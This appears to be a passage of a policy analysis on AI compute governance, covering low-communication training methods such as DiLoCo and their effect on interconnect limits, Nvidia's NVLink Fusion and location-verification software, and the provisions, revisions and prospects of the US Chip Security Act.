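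A lab that moved its largest training runs from Nvidia's chips to any of the main alternatives would also leave Nvidia's network. Google links its TPUs through its own interconnect, in groups of up to 9,216 for the TPUv7. Amazon's NeuronLink joins 144 Trainium3 chips in one system, and Converge Digest reports that Amazon can combine those systems into clusters of a million chips. SemiAnalysis expected AMD's MI400 racks to join 72 chips with Broadcom's Ethernet switches.

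### Training with less communication

In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The groups then combine their changes and start again from the result. With 500 steps between exchanges, the groups send about 500 times less data than if they exchanged updates after every step.

Published runs have grown quickly:

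| Work | Date | Largest model (weights) | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, Google DeepMind | 2023 | 400 million | Eight groups of chips |
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | Machines on three continents |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | Volunteers' machines, over the internet |

Training Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10²³ operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than GPT-6 Astra. None of these runs shows that the method works at the frontier. But a 2025 study by Google researchers, with models of up to 10 billion weights, found that DiLoCo improved relative to conventional training as models grew. A developer with hundreds of racks in one building would also have an easier task than volunteers connected by the internet.

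*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that such methods undermine limits on links between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody has published an analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training but still permit legitimate high-performance computing. A rough calculation suggests why that limit is hard to choose.

Suppose each Vera Rubin rack trains its own copy of a model with a trillion weights, which would just about fit in its 20.7 terabytes of memory. If each update takes two bytes per weight, a rack has to send 2 terabytes at every exchange. The time for an exchange is then

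exchange time = 2 terabytes / bandwidth out of the rack.

- At 2 gigabytes a second, an exchange takes 1,000 seconds. A conventional run with ten-second steps would become about 100 times slower, as the 2025 proposal intended. A run that exchanges updates once an hour would take at most 28 per cent longer.
- To make the hourly method 100 times slower as well, the limit would have to be about 5.6 megabytes a second. A rack could still send a million tokens of text a second, at four bytes each. But loading a one-terabyte model onto it would take about two days.
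- Developers could then compress the updates. Covenant-72B used a method whose designers reported good results when sending as little as 1 to 3 per cent of the changes. If compression cut the data to a hundredth, an exchange at 5.6 megabytes a second would take an hour, and the run would take at most twice as long as it would with no limit.

No one has shown that a trillion-weight model would learn well with so little communication, so a strict limit might work better than this suggests. It would also do more damage to ordinary work. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) describes a system in which Amazon processes users' prompts on Trainium3 or Trainium4 chips, then passes the work over EFA to faster chips that generate the answers. Systems like this send far more data between machines than the text alone, and a limit of a few megabytes a second would make them useless.

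Less communication also weakens cluster reports, though not as badly. If the verifier has a complete list of approved connections, the connection used for hourly exchanges is still on it. If the verifier relies on traffic patterns, it could mistake a brief hourly transfer between groups of chips for a backup, and the groups might be in different countries. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to do the most harm to workload reports and cluster limits. They expect it to do less harm to location checks and licences, which apply to each chip wherever it is.

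### Could NVLink Fusion bring in other designers' chips?

Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme lets other companies' chips use its racks. Nvidia supplies a chiplet, a small piece of silicon that the other designer builds into its own chip package. The chiplet connects to Nvidia's switches, which can join up to 72 such chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced that Amazon was designing Trainium4 to work with NVLink 6, the version in Vera Rubin, and with Nvidia's rack design. Amazon confirmed this and said its GPU and Trainium servers would be able to share the same type of rack.

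In principle, Nvidia could use the chiplet to identify each Trainium4 chip and the switches to measure how much data it exchanged. The switches can also speed up training by adding up numbers from many chips as the data passes through. They need unencrypted data to do this, so they could also be used to check updates as well as count them. None of this would let Nvidia count the operations inside Amazon's chip.

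A newer part of the programme could have an Nvidia circuit handle the data moving between another company's processor and its memory. In August 2026 Nvidia announced NVHBM, a type of high-bandwidth memory with Nvidia's own memory controller built into the bottom of each stack. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, will be the first partner to work on it. Petrie and Aarne list high-bandwidth memory among the places where a monitor could sit, although it would have to keep up with much more data than one on the network. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, over three times its NVLink traffic. Nvidia presents NVHBM only as a way to increase bandwidth and save power and chip area.

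It is unclear how much of Trainium4 will use Nvidia's switches. In August 2026 Nvidia still said Trainium4 would support NVLink Fusion. In December Amazon described Trainium4 systems with up to 1,152 tightly linked chips and twice the NeuronLink bandwidth of Trainium3, according to 智东西. That is sixteen times as many chips as the Vera Rubin version of NVLink Fusion can join. Amazon may be planning one version of Trainium4 for each network, or may now prefer NeuronLink for the largest training runs.

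Even if every Trainium4 chip used NVLink, Nvidia's equipment would cover only the connections within each rack. Amazon plans to keep EFA, and Nvidia says adopters can use as little or as much of its platform as they want. The first Trainium4 servers are due in the second half of 2027, and the programme would not cover the Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips that Anthropic already uses.

The gain in coverage would also be modest. Trainium2 chips made up roughly 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so adding all of them to Nvidia's 65 per cent would have raised coverage to about 70 per cent. Google's 18 per cent would still have been outside. The change could be much larger for Anthropic, which got nearly half of its capacity from Trainium2. But Amazon would have to accept monitoring by a competitor, which it could avoid by building its Trainium4 systems with NeuronLink.

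## Could starting with Nvidia lead to rules for every chip designer?

With the Chip Security Act, Congress is close to requiring location or inventory checks on exported advanced AI chips from any designer. Nvidia's decision to impose such checks on some customers weakens the claim that they are impractical. But the bill would not apply to chips inside the United States, where American labs have their largest known training sites. It would also let many chip owners comply without any feature on the chip.

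### How one company's first step could spread

In May 2025 Nvidia was publicly claiming that it could not track its products after selling them, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Eighteen months later it made location software a condition for foreign neoclouds. Once one designer has a working system, its competitors will find it harder to argue that the task is impossible. This could also matter legally, because the Chip Security Act directs regulators to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law.

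Nvidia could also set a technical standard. A landmark server only has to time a reply and check its signature, so it could test AMD chips as easily as Nvidia chips if both used a format it could read. The two companies could then share landmarks. At CSIS's highest estimate, the servers would cost $12.5 million a year. AMD has sold about a tenth as much computing capacity as Nvidia, so running its own network would cost AMD roughly ten times as much per unit of capacity as it would cost Nvidia. If they split the cost by capacity sold, AMD would pay about $1.1 million. Either sum is tiny for AMD, so sharing costs would matter more for features that need new hardware, such as Petrie and Aarne's processor for counting FLOP.

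Nvidia's own interests could also help. If its customers have to report where their chips are and AMD's don't, Nvidia may lose customers who object. It could drop the requirement or ask Congress to extend it to all chip designers. If Congress did, buyers could no longer avoid the check by switching to AMD, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to want its rivals bound, whatever it thinks about smuggling.

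Easier exports could give AMD a reason to follow Nvidia. The Act would have the Commerce Department recommend looser export rules for chips with accepted security mechanisms. If Nvidia's chips qualified before AMD's, AMD could lose sales in countries where export licences are hard to get. NBC News reported on a letter in which six companies urged congressional leaders to support the Act, partly because they expected it to bring "faster export approvals".

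### Which chips the Act would cover

A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Act in the House on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its sponsor, Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, later offered a revised version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

The amendment defines the chips by their US export classification, chiefly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The classification depends on a chip's performance, regardless of who designed it. Under the October 2023 export rules, a chip's score is its maximum speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in 3A090.

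| Chip | Trillions of operations a second | Bits per number | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2,000 | 8 | 16,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 16 | 21,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 4,600 | 8 | 37,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,300 | 8 | 10,000 |

All four are far above the threshold, so the Act would bind all four American designers. It would leave out general-purpose processors, chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, and chips that mainly route network traffic. Because of the last exclusion, regulators probably could not use the Act to put cluster-level checks in Nvidia's switches. TSMC makes the chips but doesn't design them, so it would not have to meet the requirements for security mechanisms, though the Commerce Department could require it to supply information about exported chips.

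The rule would apply when someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. That would include TPUs that Google shipped to its own data centre in Europe and used AMD chips that one Malaysian company sold to another. The rule apparently would not apply to chips that are already abroad and stay with their owners.

### How a company could comply

The amendment lists several acceptable mechanisms:

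- Auditors could visit the buyer's site periodically or take an inventory there.
- A company with headquarters in the United States, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, could periodically certify that it can account for all its chips. It would have to keep secure control of them throughout, including during repair and disposal.
- A landmark server could ping the chips, using secure software or firmware.
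- The Commerce Department could approve other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips to a prohibited destination.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Google could perhaps comply by certifying the TPUs in its foreign data centres, while a neocloud in Southeast Asia might have to let a server ping its AMD chips. The Act could therefore bind every designer without requiring the same governance feature on all their chips, and some chips might not need one at all.

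If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, the amendment's deadlines would fall as follows:

- By late July 2027, the Commerce Department would tell Congress which mechanisms it recommended.
- By late September 2027, it would publish proposed rules.
- By the end of 2027, it would issue final rules and require the mechanisms on exported chips.
- By the end of 2028, it would finish its first study of stronger mechanisms. It could then take up to two more years to require any of them.

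### What changed after May 2025

The original *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) was stricter and faster than the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. It proposed that every covered chip have location verification before export. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the two versions. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the provisions at length.

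| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification, within 180 days | A mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted the chip, within one year | Same, as far as it is consistent with the Commerce Department's recommendations |
| Reports of suspected diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licence holders, within 180 days | Final rules must include a reporting duty, within one year | Final rules may include one |
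| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| After that study | Department must require the mechanisms it finds appropriate | Department may require them | Department may require them |

The drafters made some of these concessions early. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text dated 15 July, accepted audits and company certifications as well as pings. By 29 August, another draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) had doubled the main deadline to one year. Nvidia did not announce its Fleet Intelligence software until that December, so the software cannot explain these changes. Rehman suspects pressure from the chip industry.

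The Act has also moved away from controlling what chips do. Before the bill existed, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who later cosponsored it, told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The May 2025 bill did not go that far, but it required the Commerce Department to study workload verification and ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The June 2026 amendment mentions neither, though the department could still study "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use.

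Under the amendment, officials also could not use the Act to demand a location check that requires physical changes to the hardware. This suits Nvidia, which already has location software. CSET found that some export-controlled chips lack the protected area it would use for ping firmware. For those chips, the department would probably have to accept a less secure program, an audit or a company's certification.

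The March version calls for "periodic" audit visits, but Rehman objects that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The alleged dummy servers in the New York smuggling case suggest this is a practical problem. The Commerce Department could reduce it by requiring visits at short notice.

### Where the Act stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0 (Huizenga, *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*).

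Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared the full House's version of the bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version in October. Congressional leaders had to negotiate a single text.

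On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to a defense bill. His was the last approval the bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Politico described it as the first time Scott had signalled support for them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

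One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final defence bill, though Bloomberg had reported that they might do so that week. The final bill's deadlines and exemptions could therefore differ from those in Huizenga's amendment.

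Passage looks likely but not certain. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65 per cent. His estimate was not specific to the Chip Security Act. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending.

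Marketplace attributes the bills' new momentum to the national security controversy around Jensen Huang, and the House committee had voted for the Act eight months before Nvidia's announcement. Nvidia and Congress seem to have been responding to the same events, so the bills' momentum is weak evidence that a company's first step leads to a law.

### What the companies have said

The chip industry opposed the Act through its trade associations. On 3 March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2026) said it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". This objection applies better to the original bill than to the version the committee approved three weeks later, which accepted audits instead of an on-chip feature.

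The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and other trade associations also wrote to the committee, asking lawmakers to evaluate possible security measures with the industry and with NIST, the US government's standards agency, before requiring any. AMD and Nvidia belong to the SIA, and Google and Amazon belong to the CCIA. Both associations opposed the Act, but an association's letter is not reliable evidence of what each member would accept.

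Rep. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could build the required safeguards. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

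Foster has an interest in making the Act look practical, but other evidence supports him. Engineers have timed signed replies from an H100, and Nvidia now requires location software abroad. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". This evidence largely settles that location checks are feasible on Nvidia's recent chips, at least checks accurate enough to tell one country from another.

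It is less clear whether Nvidia wants the same duty for its competitors. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his export bill and asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?" The exchange doesn't show that Nvidia supports the Chip Security Act, which is a separate bill. But Nvidia has become more willing to accept controls it used to resist.

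### How ready Nvidia's rivals are

Google may be better prepared than Nvidia was. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters in 2025 that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips, and other AI chips in its data centres, for security. Google did not comment. A company's internal records don't prove anything to an outsider, but under Huizenga's amendment Google could turn them into a formal certification if regulators accepted its controls.

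Amazon is in a similar position, since its Trainium chips sit in its own data centres. Most of the work for both companies would probably be documenting their controls and submitting to checks. Google's task would get harder if it sold TPUs to foreign companies that ran their own sites.

AMD would have more to do because, like Nvidia, it sells chips through server makers and resellers, so it can't certify from its own records where they all are. It would need its customers' help with audits, or a system that could ping its chips. Nvidia's experience would help AMD see what customers will accept and which problems arise at scale. But AMD couldn't just install Fleet Intelligence, because that program reads data from Nvidia GPUs and depends on Nvidia's certificates.

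### What could stop the rules from spreading

**A voluntary scheme could take the place of a law.** Opponents of the Act have argued for something like this. The DQIndia article accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but objects to the government requiring it. Nvidia's scheme has not displaced the Act so far, since Scott gave his approval three days after Nvidia announced its new requirement.

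Nvidia's scheme could still weaken the law. The Commerce Department might decide that Fleet Intelligence was good enough and not look for anything more secure. Regulators would then rely on a tool that Nvidia runs, and Nvidia has only briefly described how it determines location. If the final bill failed, the department could also treat Nvidia's promise as a reason not to regulate AMD.

**Nvidia's system could be hard for others to use.** A common rule needs a published format for a chip's signed reply, a way to check each designer's certificates, and landmarks that every designer can trust. Nvidia runs the service that receives Fleet Intelligence's data, and AMD would be unlikely to want to send its customers' data to Nvidia. CSET's proposal for a certified third party to run the landmarks would make it easier to include AMD.

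**Compliance could strengthen Nvidia's lead.** Writing the software and running the servers costs much the same however many chips a company sells, so small designers would pay more per chip. The Commerce Department could also give Nvidia's customers easier licences before other designers were ready. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how busy customers' GPUs are, which could help Nvidia judge when those customers will need more. The Act's choice of mechanisms would limit the first two advantages, because a start-up with a few foreign customers could use audits.

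**Foreign chips could lead to a waiver.** Under the June 2026 amendment, the Commerce Department would compare American chips with foreign ones every year. It could waive the requirements if three conditions were met: the requirements unduly burdened American competitiveness, they were inconsistent with national security, and other export powers had failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Large exports of Huawei's chips could therefore help end the requirements for AMD, Google and Amazon as well as for Nvidia.

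The Act would largely stop AMD from using the lack of a location check to attract foreign buyers, since its exports would need an accepted mechanism too. But AMD could still advertise that its chips don't report workloads or limit use, because competitors would have no duty to add either feature if Nvidia did.

### From exports to training runs

Extending the checks from Nvidia to every American chip designer would help a little against smuggling, because Nvidia dominates sales to outside buyers. Its rivals' share of those sales should grow as AMD ships more chips and Google sells more TPUs.

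The Act would add almost no constraint on frontier training. Huizenga's amendment bars officials from reading the Act as applying any requirement to covered chips in the United States. Chips at Amazon's campus in Indiana, Google's large sites in Oklahoma and Nebraska, and SpaceXAI's Colossus sites would all be exempt. A lab could build a cluster of any size in the United States without having to report it under the Act. Even abroad, an audit or a ping would show where the chips were, but not whether they were training a model.

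The exemption leaves a gap for smugglers too. If someone bought chips from an American reseller and secretly shipped them to China, the Act's checks would not detect the export, because no one has to register or ping chips inside the United States. The company in the Texas smuggling case did export chips from the United States.

Designers might reduce this gap even if no law requires it. American and foreign customers buy the same chips, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* treats as a danger. But because the chips are the same, a designer that put ping support in its standard firmware would probably include it on domestic chips too. A later law could then require American owners to turn it on in chips they already have.

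The Act would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help countries verify a treaty on AI. The record would give inspectors a starting list of large foreign clusters that use chips from any American designer, but they would still need a separate list of the chips in the United States.

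Congress would have to pass another law to get that list or to require reports on domestic training runs. The Chip Security Act relies on export control law for its penalties and enforcement, which makes it a poor basis for regulating a lab that trains a model in Indiana on chips that never leave the country. But Congress could impose such a duty directly on the few companies with enough chips for a frontier run, whether or not Nvidia had acted first.
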